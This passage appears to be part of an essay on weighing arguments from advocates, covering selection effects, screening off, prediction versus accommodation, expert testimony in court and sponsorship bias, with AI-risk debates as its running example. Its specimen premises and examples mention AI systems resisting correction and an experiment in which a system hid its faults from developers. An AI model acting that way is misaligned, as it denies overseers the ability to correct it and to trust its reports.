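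Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a reader inspects every argument quickly, enough to notice glaring gaps. A candidate argument for a conclusion passes her inspection with probability 0.3 if the conclusion is true and 0.1 if it is false, and each try is independent of the others. The advocate keeps going through his *n* candidates and shows her one that passes if he has one. All she learns is that at least one passed, which has a likelihood ratio of

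(1 − 0.7ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The numerator is the probability that at least one candidate passes if the conclusion is true, and the denominator is the probability of this if the conclusion is false. The last column of the table assumes that she initially gave the conclusion a 50% chance of being true.

| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one passes if the conclusion is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence afterwards |
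|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |

An advocate who tries twenty times to build an argument will very probably have something presentable even if he is wrong. His argument is therefore almost no evidence to a reader who can't inspect it more closely, though the same argument would have been respectable evidence if it had been someone's only attempt.

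Treating an advocate's attempts as independent overstates how much the later ones add. Most people's twentieth idea for an argument resembles their nineteenth, and if the nineteenth failed because of a hidden flaw, the twentieth probably has the same flaw. So twenty related attempts may count as only five or six independent ones.

On the other hand, a reader should count other people's attempts too. Many people write about the dangers of AI, and many write about why the dangers are exaggerated, but she mostly sees the essays that others found convincing enough to pass on. Even if every author was an honest inquirer who wrote a single essay, the one that reaches her was selected from a large number, though nobody planned the selection. Knowing that its author was sincere would not tell her how many other essays went unnoticed.

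How hard an advocate searched for an argument matters less when the inspection is stricter. If arguments for a bad conclusion passed only 1% of the time instead of 10%, the ratio after twenty tries would be about 5.5 instead of 1.1. Mathematical proof is the extreme case. A careful check would pass no proof of a false theorem, so the number of earlier failed proofs makes no difference. The calculation shows why it is worth trying to inspect an argument about AI closely, though how closely a reader can do so is a separate question.

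### When good arguments count against a conclusion

The ratio in the table never falls below 1, however many arguments the advocate tries, because the reader knows only that at least one passed, and that is always at least slightly more likely if the conclusion is true. If she also knows that the argument she sees is his best, even a good one can lower her confidence.

*Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a page on the website of the essayist Gwern Branwen, treats arguments as data points of varying strength. They tend to be stronger if the conclusion is true, but strong and weak ones turn up either way. In an example calculated there by a chat participant called nshepperd, a listener hears four good arguments for a conclusion. Taken at face value, their combined likelihood ratio is 2.34. But if she knows they are the best of a larger number, she also knows that all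 the others were weaker than the weakest of the four. An argument is only 0.744 times as likely to be that weak if the conclusion is true as if it is false, so each argument held back multiplies the ratio by 0.744:

- best four of six: 2.34 × 0.744² ≈ 1.29 (the inputs shown here are rounded)
- best four of ten: 2.34 × 0.744⁶ ≈ 0.40

Someone who starts at 50% confidence should rise to 70% if these four arguments are the only ones, and to 56% if they are the best four of six. If they are the best four of ten, she should fall to 29%. Her confidence should start to fall when there are seven arguments, where the likelihood ratio is about 0.96.

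The arguments she didn't hear explain this seemingly paradoxical result. If the conclusion were true, ten arguments would probably have included better ones than these four. The four are decent evidence for the conclusion, but the absence of anything better among the other six is stronger evidence against it. The same reasoning applies to the earlier illustration. An advocate with twenty candidate arguments could expect about six to pass inspection if his conclusion were true and about two if it were false. If the reader somehow learned that exactly one had passed, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.025, which is strong evidence against his conclusion.

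People do reason like this, at least in simple games. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, begin with a juror who thinks a defendant more likely to be innocent after the prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. To study this, they invented a contest about five hidden sticks, each one to nine inches long. One contestant wins if a judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides that they average less. Each may show the judge one stick. Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a six-inch stick. If that is his longest, the other four are at most six inches, and the average of all five is probably nearer four.

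The experiment's 723 participants first said which stick they thought a contestant would show from an example set, and then played the judge. Among the 67% who expected contestants to show their strongest stick first, a weak stick backfired, lowering their average belief in the contestant's side to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the rest, the average stayed close to neutral, at 50.1. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control what people expected, and that the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as attentiveness.

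The finding fits the calculation, but the contest also shows how much a listener needs to know before she can treat a weak argument as evidence against its conclusion. The judge knew that there were five sticks and that none was longer than nine inches. Nobody knows how many arguments about AI there are to find or how strong the best possible one would be. Advocates also don't always lead with their best argument. They may choose one that fits in a newspaper column or one that a general audience can follow. Barnett and colleagues also mention speakers who avoid their strongest evidence to look neutral. A critic who reads a short article about AI and says "if that's the best they can do" needs some reason to think the article contains their best argument.

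Selection can even make evidence more informative. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared the highest results from a large sample with the same number of results taken at random. They identified mathematical conditions under which the selected results are always better for a decision-maker, and others under which they are always worse. Selection can help because a decision-maker who sees the highest of ten results, and knows there were ten, also learns that the other nine were no higher.

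### Weak evidence or none

Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero, according to the title of a 2023 LessWrong post, though some readers take the parable to mean that an advocate's argument is worth nothing. The sentence at the bottom of the clever arguer's sheet depended only on who paid him, but whether he could fill the rest of the sheet depended partly on the boxes. A convincing case usually takes more work to make when the conclusion is false, because there are fewer good facts to find. A prosecutor who would seek a conviction regardless may still produce camera footage of the defendant committing the crime. The footage is strong evidence whatever his reason for wanting a conviction, since he could hardly have found it if the defendant had been somewhere else.

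The reply is right, but the search-effort table shows how little it guarantees. An advocate's plausible case is evidence to the extent that the advocate might have failed to make one. If almost anyone could make a plausible case for either side in an afternoon, such a case is very weak evidence, and if readers find it convincing, their standards are too low, which is a problem in addition to the advocate's bias.

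A commenter on *Against the Bottom Line* explains why an advocate can't use this to make his listener believe whatever he likes. If she knows his policy, any attempt to persuade her may backfire. When the speaker who reports any three heads he can find succeeds, the listener's confidence that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 59%. When he can't find three, it falls to about 1%, because that happens 29.9% of the time with a coin that favours tails and only 0.3% of the time with one that favours heads. He succeeds much more often than he fails, so she makes many small moves towards his conclusion and a few large ones away from it, and her average confidence stays at 50%. He can prevent her from learning anything by saying nothing or by varying his behaviour, but he can't make her less accurate overall.

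All of this requires the listener to notice when the advocate fails. An advocate who can't find three heads will normally keep quiet, and a listener who didn't know he was looking won't realise that his silence means anything. Readers of arguments about AI are usually in this position, because they see the published essays but don't know who tried to write one and gave up.

### Dismissing everything as filtered

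Learning about filtered evidence gives people an easy excuse for ignoring arguments they dislike. Someone can say that her opponent chose his facts to suit his conclusion, which is nearly always true to some extent, and keep her old belief. Yudkowsky warns against this, writing that "a blue stamp on box B is still evidence." He reasons that a person who is annoyed by a contrary argument generally knows the subject already, has taken a side, and has probably heard that side's best arguments. We usually discount an advocate's case because he may be hiding good evidence for the other side, but she already has that evidence and has counted it, so she can't count it again as something he left out.

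Suppose someone accepts the optimism specimen, and a worried researcher shows her an experiment in which a system hid its faults from its developers. He picked it because it supports R3 and undermines O2, and he would not have mentioned an experiment that came out the other way. His motive is no reason to give this experiment less weight if she already knows the ones that came out the other way. Otherwise, she should find out how many there were before deciding what this one shows. The same applies to a worried reader who hears from an optimist about a dangerous fault that engineers caught in time.

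A newcomer has much better grounds for caution. Yudkowsky advises people to be especially wary when they first hear about a subject and hear only one side, since they can't guess what the speaker left out. He thinks that, in a way, nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes, and then they know it is solid. A listener can learn from how weak the best opposing case is.

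Courts use the same principle. Any given piece of evidence helps either the prosecution or the defence, so one of them has a motive to present it, and in theory the court sees everything. Yudkowsky considers two clever arguers almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are two boxes. He is less hopeful about questions with many possible answers, where the truth may not suit either party. The debate about AI has more than two possible answers. For example, evidence that AI will cause serious harm well short of a catastrophe may be of little use to someone arguing for doom, and even less to someone arguing that all will be well.

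### When nobody knows the speaker's policy

Each of these calculations assumes that the listener knows the speaker's policy, but essays about AI don't come with a statement of how their authors chose what to include. Abram Demski argued in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that missing information is not the only difficulty. According to a summary in the discussion of his post, a listener who hears a speaker say X can update perfectly only by knowing why the speaker said it, which in the worst case requires knowing everything the speaker will say in the future. Demski described the result as something to bother orthodox Bayesians with, since they think that rational people always update by the rules of probability. The result is a limit on perfect reasoning, and a rough estimate of a speaker's policy can still be much better than none.

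A reader who doesn't know how an advocate chose his material can still set limits on how much his argument proves. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) uses the example of a die whose result a speaker describes as either "one to four" or "three to six". If he says "one to four", simply ruling out five and six would make the chance of a three 1/4, but the actual chance depends on how he chooses when the result is a three or a four and both descriptions are true. It is 1/6 if he chooses at random, zero if he always says "three to six" when he can, and 1/3 if he says "one to four" for every three but never for a four. A listener who knows nothing about his habits can therefore say only that the chance is between zero and 1/3. The paper proposes rules for updating in such cases. A reader of an advocate's essay can likewise work out what it would be worth under the most and least flattering assumptions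 about how its author chose his material. If her conclusion is the same under both, she doesn't need to know which is correct.

The policy is hardest to detect when a whole community shares it. A single biased reporter stands out because her reports differ from everyone else's. Davis imagines a town in which people lose friends and promotions if they mention more than one fact that helps the other side for every three that help their own. Nobody lies, and many try to be fair, but a visitor who compares their accounts will find that they all lean the same way and may mistake this for independent agreement.

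Davis also estimates the damage with a toy model. It has nine relevant facts, three favouring each side and three favouring neither, and a score for how evenly public discussion covers them. When open partisans suppress all three awkward facts, the score falls about 19% below its maximum. When people keep to the three-to-one limit, it falls only about 4%, because each of them can mention one awkward fact and they don't all choose the same one. Davis rightly tells readers to be sceptical of his assumptions, since the score depends heavily on them. He suggests that people say openly how they filter what they report, so that others can correct for it.

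*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a 2023 reply to Demski by a forum user called RationalDino, describes a situation similar to that of many people who read about AI. There are two camps, each with some reliable sources, and the reader doesn't know how many. If one camp persuades her, she will believe most of its sources and disbelieve most of the other camp's. Her view of the question and her view of the sources then support each other, and it is hard to tell when contrary reports should make her abandon both. RationalDino claimed that forming rational opinions in these conditions is intractable and sometimes impossible to compute. The post doesn't define the problem mathematically or prove the claim, and a commenter asked for both. Another commenter pointed out that readers can compare each camp's reports with the text of a proposed law, a court's ruling or a scientific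 paper.

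## Does checking an argument make its origin irrelevant?

When two camps disagree about a law or a scientific paper, a reader can look it up, and once she has read it, it hardly matters which camp told her about it. Arguments may work the same way. If she has checked every step of an essay about AI and found nothing wrong, she may think she no longer needs to know why the author wrote it.

### Screening off

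Yudkowsky defended a version of this view in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). One fact *screens off* another when the second adds no information once you know the first. In his example, a sprinkler makes a pavement slippery. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it is running, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who also knows that the sprinkler is running should say 90%, the same as if she knew only about the sprinkler.

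Yudkowsky thinks that an expert's authority works like the night. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts come to believe the claims because of those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and tells a listener nothing more once he has the arguments themselves:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

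Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener reasonably gives the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the delinquent's 10%. If both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist's statement is at most slightly more credible.

A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* liked the conclusion but found no support for it, and thought it just as plausible that authority screens off evidence. The support is the assumption that good arguments cause experts to believe things, and not the reverse. An argument doesn't screen off authority if the expert also knows something he left out of it, since his belief then carries information that the argument doesn't.

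The same reasoning applies to motives. An author's commitment to his conclusion can only affect which argument he produces and how good it is, so a reader who knew exactly how good the argument was would learn nothing more from knowing about his commitment.

Yudkowsky requires the listener to know enough to follow the argument, and the speaker to have given all of it. He admits that nobody can stop relying on authority completely, because a good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and because judging some steps takes intuitions that come with thirty years of experience. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he has found an error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

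An author's motive stops mattering only if the reader can find every relevant flaw and omission in the argument. This is harder when the author is an advocate, who has a reason to leave out counterevidence that an author with less expertise would leave out by accident.

### When the check is imperfect

Suppose that 30% of an inquirer's arguments contain a serious flaw, and that a checker misses 20% of such flaws but never rejects a sound argument. Out of 100 arguments, all 70 sound ones pass, along with 6 of the 30 flawed ones. So 6 of the 76 arguments that pass are flawed, or about 8%. The table compares this with the rate for an advocate whose arguments are flawed twice as often. All the numbers are invented.

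| Source of the argument | Chance of a serious flaw beforehand | Flaws the checker misses | Chance of a flaw after it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquirer | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Advocate | 60% | 20% | 23% |
| Advocate whose flaws are better hidden | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| Either one, with perfect checking | 30% or 60% | 0% | 0% |

The flaws in an advocate's argument could be harder to find than those in an inquirer's, even if the advocate is honest. He tries the argument on his friends and fixes whatever they notice, so the remaining flaws are the ones that are hard to notice. An inquirer also revises her work, but sometimes a criticism makes her give up the conclusion, and then she doesn't publish the essay.

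The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds of a flaw after passing = odds of a flaw beforehand × share of flaws missed

The odds that the advocate's argument has a flaw start at 60 to 40, which is 3.5 times the inquirer's odds of 30 to 70. If the same checker examines both arguments and finds no flaw in either, the advocate's odds are still 3.5 times as high, however careful she is. But if she misses only 1% of flaws, the chance of a flaw is 1.5% for the advocate's argument and 0.4% for the inquirer's, a difference small enough to ignore. Someone who can't check at all is left with the original 60% and 30%.

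More checkers help if they notice different things. Suppose five people check the advocate's argument in the third row and none finds a flaw. If each independently misses 60% of flaws, the chance that the argument is flawed drops from 47% to about 10%. If all five miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 47%.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If the reader would be 50% confident in the conclusion without the argument, and a sound argument would make her certain, then she should be about 96% confident after checking the inquirer's argument and 76% after checking the argument whose flaws are better hidden. Her confidence differs only because of who wrote the argument, since she read the same words with the same care in both cases.

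### Predicting a result and fitting one

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether the same result supports the same theory more strongly if the theory *predicted* it than if the theory *accommodated* it. A theory predicts a result if the theorist didn't use that result to construct the theory, and accommodates it if she built the theory to fit it. An accommodating theorist starts from the data and looks for a theory that entails them, much as an advocate starts from a conclusion and looks for premises that entail it.

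According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Whewell thought that a theory couldn't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* lists Leibniz, Popper and Kuhn among those who gave prediction extra weight, and Mill and the economist John Maynard Keynes among those who refused to.

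Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, and he thought this ground made the hypothesis stronger. If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it first adds nothing. On this view, a reader who knows all the grounds for R3 does not need to know when its author first wanted it to be true.

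Maher's thought experiment supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin tosses that look random, then recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another person writes down the same hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. The same 99 results have been confirmed for both people, yet nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher explains that she probably has a reliable method, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2⁹⁹.

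Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. It then makes little or no difference whether a forecaster predicted the tosses or watched them first, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. This looks like screening off, since people need to know how the forecaster arrived at the sequence only when they can't see the pattern themselves.

Peter Lipton thought that theorists who accommodate data are tempted to fudge. The phlogiston theory, for example, held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, the theory's defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Anyone can see that fudge, and so can ignore the history. But scientists are imperfect judges of whether a theory is coherent, and the person who fudged it may be the worst judge. The fact that a theorist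 had to fit awkward data is therefore evidence that the theory contains a fudge nobody has spotted.

Roger White (2003) compares a theorist to an archer. A theorist may end up with a theory that entails the data because she designed it to, or because her way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth. Her success is evidence of good aim only if she didn't design the theory to fit. White claims that this difference matters even to an observer who has all the scientific community's evidence, because nobody is completely sure how reliable the community's standards and instruments are. If he is right, even an expert who checks an argument can't treat its origin as entirely irrelevant, since she never knows exactly how many flaws she misses.

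Others have tried to say when the history matters and when it doesn't. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when the theorist's methods don't guard against *overfitting*, which means fitting a theory to the accidental errors in the data as well as to the real pattern. A curve with enough bends can pass through any set of points and still predict the next one badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a family of curves will predict:

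estimated accuracy = log(probability of the data given the best-fitting curve) − number of adjustable parameters

With natural logarithms, an extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. When scientists can calculate and compare two theories' scores, Hitchcock and Sober see no reason to ask who predicted what. Successful prediction is a reason to expect a better score when nobody knows the theories or the methods behind them.

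Arguments about AI also have adjustable parts, such as the pace meant by "gradually" in O1, but nobody can count them or deduct a fixed penalty for each. So an argument's history is usually informative to its readers.

John Worrall asks whether a theorist needed a result to construct her theory, regardless of what she actually used, so readers can apply his test without studying the author's biography. For example, planets sometimes appear to move backwards when seen from the earth. Copernicus's theory implies this naturally, because the earth overtakes other planets as it orbits the sun, while Ptolemy's followers had to add smaller circles to the planets' paths to produce it. A reader can likewise ask whether anyone who didn't already want to reach RC would have a reason to believe R3.

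Finnur Dellsén argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (2021) that accommodation also has an advantage, because data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if the hypothesis came afterwards. Someone who has publicly predicted that AI systems will hide their faults, or that they won't, has a reputation at stake in the next experiment, and so has more reason to tamper with the results than a theorist who waits for them.

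### A proof and two arguments about AI

The proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² can be checked completely. "Odd" means the same thing in every line, a missing step would be visible, and no further fact about numbers could overturn the result, so its author's hopes make no difference.

Some claims about the world come close to this. Deborah Mayo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, imagines someone who adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students and proposes the result as the class average. That person built the hypothesis to fit the data, and it was bound to fit, but it would not have fitted if it had been false.

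The specimen arguments look a little like proofs because their conclusions follow from numbered premises. An advocate can always choose premises that lead to the desired conclusion, just as a theorist can always make a theory fit known data. The premises are harder to check than the logic, and each gives an author some freedom.

| Premise | Words that can stretch | A comparison the author might choose | Something he might leave out |
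|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | "highly capable", "pursue goals" | A chess program that plays to win | Capable systems that only answer questions |
| R2 | "reliably", "verify" | Parents who can't choose their children's values | Partial control that is good enough in practice |
| R3 | "resist correction" | An employee who hides mistakes to keep his job | Systems with goals too brief to be worth defending |
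| R4 | "substantial chance" | An invasion by a stronger army | Defences, including other AI systems |
| O1 | "gradually", "somewhat more capable" | Successive models of a car | A new method that produces a sudden jump |
| O2 | "visible", "limited harm" | Early aircraft, whose crashes exposed faults in design | Faults that appear only in very capable systems |
| O3 | "strong", "reliable" | A carmaker that recalls a faulty model | The incentive to release a product before competitors do |
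| O4 | "almost certainly" | Boilers that stopped exploding once engineers understood them | Industries that left known faults unrepaired for years |

A reader who checks premises one at a time can miss a word that changes meaning between them. In a weak sense, a chess program pursues the goal of winning, so R1 is easy to accept. R3 is plausible only in a stronger sense, in which a system keeps track of its goal across many situations and recognises that being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal. The reader can accept each premise by choosing the sense that makes it plausible, but the conclusion follows only if "goals" means the same thing throughout. The optimism specimen has the same weakness with "visible". In O2, a fault might count as visible because a determined engineer could find it, whereas O4 needs failures that developers actually see and can't ignore.

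An author who keeps the conclusion fixed and rewords a premise until it sounds right will tend to use words in slightly different senses in different places, even without intending to. An inquirer can make the same mistake, but she is more likely to treat the difficulty of stating R3 precisely as a reason to doubt it.

Comparisons are also hard to check, because the reader can't see which ones the author rejected. She can confirm that early crashes led to safer aircraft, but she can't tell how many other technologies the author passed over because their histories were less encouraging. Likewise, some employees do hide their mistakes, but others report them.

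Omissions are harder to check, because they leave nothing on the page to examine. *Fast take-off* is the idea that AI could go from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time, which would contradict O1. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it would have been unreasonable to be very confident of fast take-off in the early or mid-2000s, because its defenders hadn't yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower one. When other people later published such arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to slow take-off, though the post doesn't claim that there is now a consensus against the fast version. A careful reader in 2005 could have found every sentence in the early essays reasonable and still not noticed that these counterarguments were missing. Their absence isn't evidence of motive, since people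 also overlook counterarguments honestly.

Turning either specimen argument into a formal proof would define its terms precisely and expose any missing steps, but most of the disagreement is about whether real AI systems fit the definitions, which a proof would not settle.

### Readers who can't check

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described being unable to check arguments. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes in the solar system, and thought Velikovsky was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously right, and then the replies to those rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another,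 so Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say and refuses to let clever arguments change his mind.

He reasons that if false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then an argument's sounding convincing is no evidence that it is true. He thinks most people should treat unfamiliar arguments this way most of the time, because anyone who acts on every argument she can't answer can be manipulated by whoever argues best. He concedes that only people who never learn to do this can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong, though they are also more likely to become cranks or terrorists.

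In the comments, a reader called celandine13 replied that checking isn't so hard. She can't follow everything in a biomedical paper, but she can see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and whether a claim depends on one hypothesis or on five that must all be true. Another commenter answered that he knew people with science doctorates who were equally confident and thought global warming was a hoax. People's confidence in their own checking is evidently a poor guide to how many flaws they miss. Chris Hallquist wrote that anyone who accepts a single author's argument without looking further is trusting that author to have the facts right and to have left out nothing relevant.

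In Hallquist's experience, if he kept reading replies and counter-replies, it eventually became clear who was right. Alexander thought this worked for creationism because biologists have answered creationists point by point, while historians rarely answer people like Velikovsky. How well a layperson can check an argument therefore depends partly on whether competent opponents have responded to it. Writers on each side of the AI debate do answer each other, but a reader who can't judge the answers may, like Alexander, be persuaded by each one in turn.

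### The futurists and their critics

A reader in that position may judge the people instead. In October 2017 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil published "Know Thy Futurist" in Boston Review. She divided futurists into four groups by whether they expect a *singularity*, a point at which accelerating technology transforms existence, and whether they worry about the future. She described the enthusiasts who expect a singularity as mostly wealthy white men who "have never been oppressed". She described those who expect one and worry about it as mostly men who had read dystopian science fiction in their youth, and included Yudkowsky's followers and some effective altruists among them. The third group, in her account, sold technological optimism to the rich. Her own group, mainly women, gay men and people of colour, didn't expect a singularity but worried about algorithms already in use, such as those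 that help judges decide on prison sentences.

Alexander objected in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) that O'Neil never argued about the future. He read her as saying that the first three groups were wrong because of who belonged to them, and that the fourth was therefore right. He added that people can worry about present algorithms without dismissing later dangers, just as a climate scientist can study both hurricanes and the eventual flooding of cities. An AI conference at Asilomar, organised by people mainly interested in the distant future, had given a good deal of time to algorithmic bias.

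Alexander's summary of O'Neil's reasoning is harsher than her essay deserves. O'Neil began by saying she wanted to understand futurists' motivations and backgrounds, "however unscientifically", to prepare for a political struggle over whose vision would prevail. The sources of people's money and influence are relevant to that purpose. She also gave reasons for worrying about present algorithms. But she called the dangers that worry the second group unlikely, and told readers there was no need to imagine a hypothetical future of suffering. Those are claims about AI, and her only support for them was a description of the people who disagree.

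Ben Hoffman, another blogger, defended her distrust. He suggested that most people are more likely to meet abstract arguments from someone recruiting allies than from someone describing reality. Others can exploit them if they take arguments at face value, so it makes sense for them to check first whether the speaker is a friend. He found this sad and agreed that somebody has to deal with what futurists actually argue. He thought that people who wanted a hearing should find hard-to-fake ways to show they were trustworthy.

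Hoffman gives a good reason for a reader who can't check an essay's argument not to be persuaded by it, and Alexander gives much the same reason for ignoring Velikovsky. But it is no reason for the reader to move towards the other side. Before adopting the views of O'Neil's group, she needs some evidence that its members are more reliable about the future of AI, and the fact that they share her politics isn't evidence of that.

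### Was the research done for the lawsuit?

American judges regularly have to assess arguments they can't fully check. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995), two children claimed that their limb defects came from Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. The Supreme Court had told federal judges to keep unreliable science out of their courtrooms. Judge Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit appeals court remarked that he and his colleagues, "largely untrained in science", now had to settle disputes between respected scientists about what counted as good science.

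He said one "very significant fact" was whether experts were reporting research they had done independently of the litigation or had formed their opinions in order to testify. Payment alone didn't disqualify them, since few experts testify for nothing. But an expert who recorded his findings before anyone hired him has less room to tailor his testimony. Independent research must also meet other people's standards to attract funding. And when few scientists are already working on a question, lawyers have less opportunity to shop for one who will say what they want.

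These reasons concern flaws and search effort that a judge can't see, so the question is less useful where something else checks the work or where everybody in a field works for the courts. The judges made an exception for fingerprint and DNA analysis, whose practitioners develop their expertise for use in trials. Experts who had done their research for a case could instead show that it had been peer reviewed and published. Or they could explain exactly how they had reached their conclusions and point to an objective source showing that a recognised minority of scientists worked in the same way.

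None of the children's experts had studied whether Bendectin causes limb defects before lawyers hired them for this or a related case, and none had published their work on the drug in a scientific journal. But the court didn't reject all of them for those reasons. It excluded one, who said Bendectin had caused these particular defects but offered no testable way of ruling out other causes. If there had been no other problem, it would have been inclined to give the rest a chance to show their methods were sound.

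The testimony also failed on arithmetic. About one child in a thousand is born with a limb defect whether or not the mother took Bendectin. If the drug raised this to exactly two in a thousand, half of the affected children whose mothers took it would have had the defect anyway. California law required the families to show that the drug had more likely than not caused the harm, so their statistical experts had to show that it more than doubled the risk. None of them claimed that it did. The judges could check this for themselves, and the testimony would have failed in the same way even if the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit.

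## Do arguments made to order turn out worse?

The judges in the Bendectin case were wary of research done for a lawsuit because they expected it to be worse than other research. The calculation about hidden flaws rested on the same expectation and used invented numbers for how often an advocate's arguments go wrong. Researchers have tested parts of this expectation. Some have studied how arguing for a fixed conclusion affects the arguer's own beliefs. Others have compared company-funded research with other research, or measured how readers respond to persuasion and to learning of a conflict of interest. A finding about one of these doesn't settle the others, because a person can talk himself into a view and still write an accurate report, and readers can distrust a report that is sound.

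### What arguing does to the arguer

People usually argue for things they already believe, so it is hard to tell whether arguing changed their minds. Debating tournaments avoid this problem because the organisers randomly decide who proposes a motion and who opposes it. If the two sides end up with different beliefs, either the assignment or chance caused the difference. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, covering 19 motions. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic. Just before speaking, they estimated how likely it was that certain factual claims were true and that the proposing side would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize.

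One debate was on a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, and a debater might have to estimate the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free travel area. Before the debaters knew the motions, the two sides' factual beliefs were the same on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by 7 percentage points, because each side gave higher probabilities to the claims that suited it. The two sides' confidence about the other rooms differed by about 6 points. There was no clear gap in how they divided money between charities until after the debate.

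Much like hired barristers, these debaters argued for a side they had been given, and within fifteen minutes they had begun to believe it. An author's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that the author began with an open question, since someone who sets out to defend a conclusion may soon come to believe it.

Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience showed about half the gap in factual beliefs, but no smaller gap in confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 euros to 50 made no clear difference. The effect also varied a lot by topic. On a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average.

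Arguing a side reduced accuracy only slightly. Adjudicators who answered the same questions with no side to defend had a 69% chance of winning the prize, against about 65% for the debaters. Under the scoring rule, anyone who answered "50%" to every question would have had a 75% chance, so neither group knew much about these facts and both were overconfident. The average effect across all three measures was only about a fifth of the effect found in earlier laboratory experiments. To explain the gap, Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have preferred striking results, and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics that left people plenty of room to persuade themselves.

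The surveys measured what the debaters believed, but nobody checked whether their speeches contained more errors as a result. The debaters were mostly students who defended each position for about an hour. The gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large on the second day of the tournaments, but the researchers couldn't track it after that.

### What sponsors get for their money

Medicine has much better evidence about the quality of the work itself, because most reports of clinical trials state who funded them and thousands of trials address similar questions. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funder. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

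Studies with industry sponsorship were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At the first ratio, if 60 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate quality and the evidence for the second as low quality. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often.

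Standard quality checks did not explain the difference. Reviewers normally check whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed upcoming assignments, kept track of patients who dropped out and reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on all of these, and better on *blinding*, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, said in a University of Sydney (2017) announcement that there was no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases".

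*Industry funding by itself is not a reason for rating down studies* lists some choices that the standard checks don't cover. A company can test its drug against a placebo when an effective treatment already exists, or against a poor version of a rival treatment. It can combine outcomes of unequal importance into one score, so that relief of a minor symptom counts towards the same total as a life saved. It can also frame the conclusions around an objective other than the one the trial was designed to test. The researchers may carry out every step correctly and still have asked a question that was likely to give the answer the company wanted. An essayist has similar freedom in choosing what to compare AI to, such as early aircraft.

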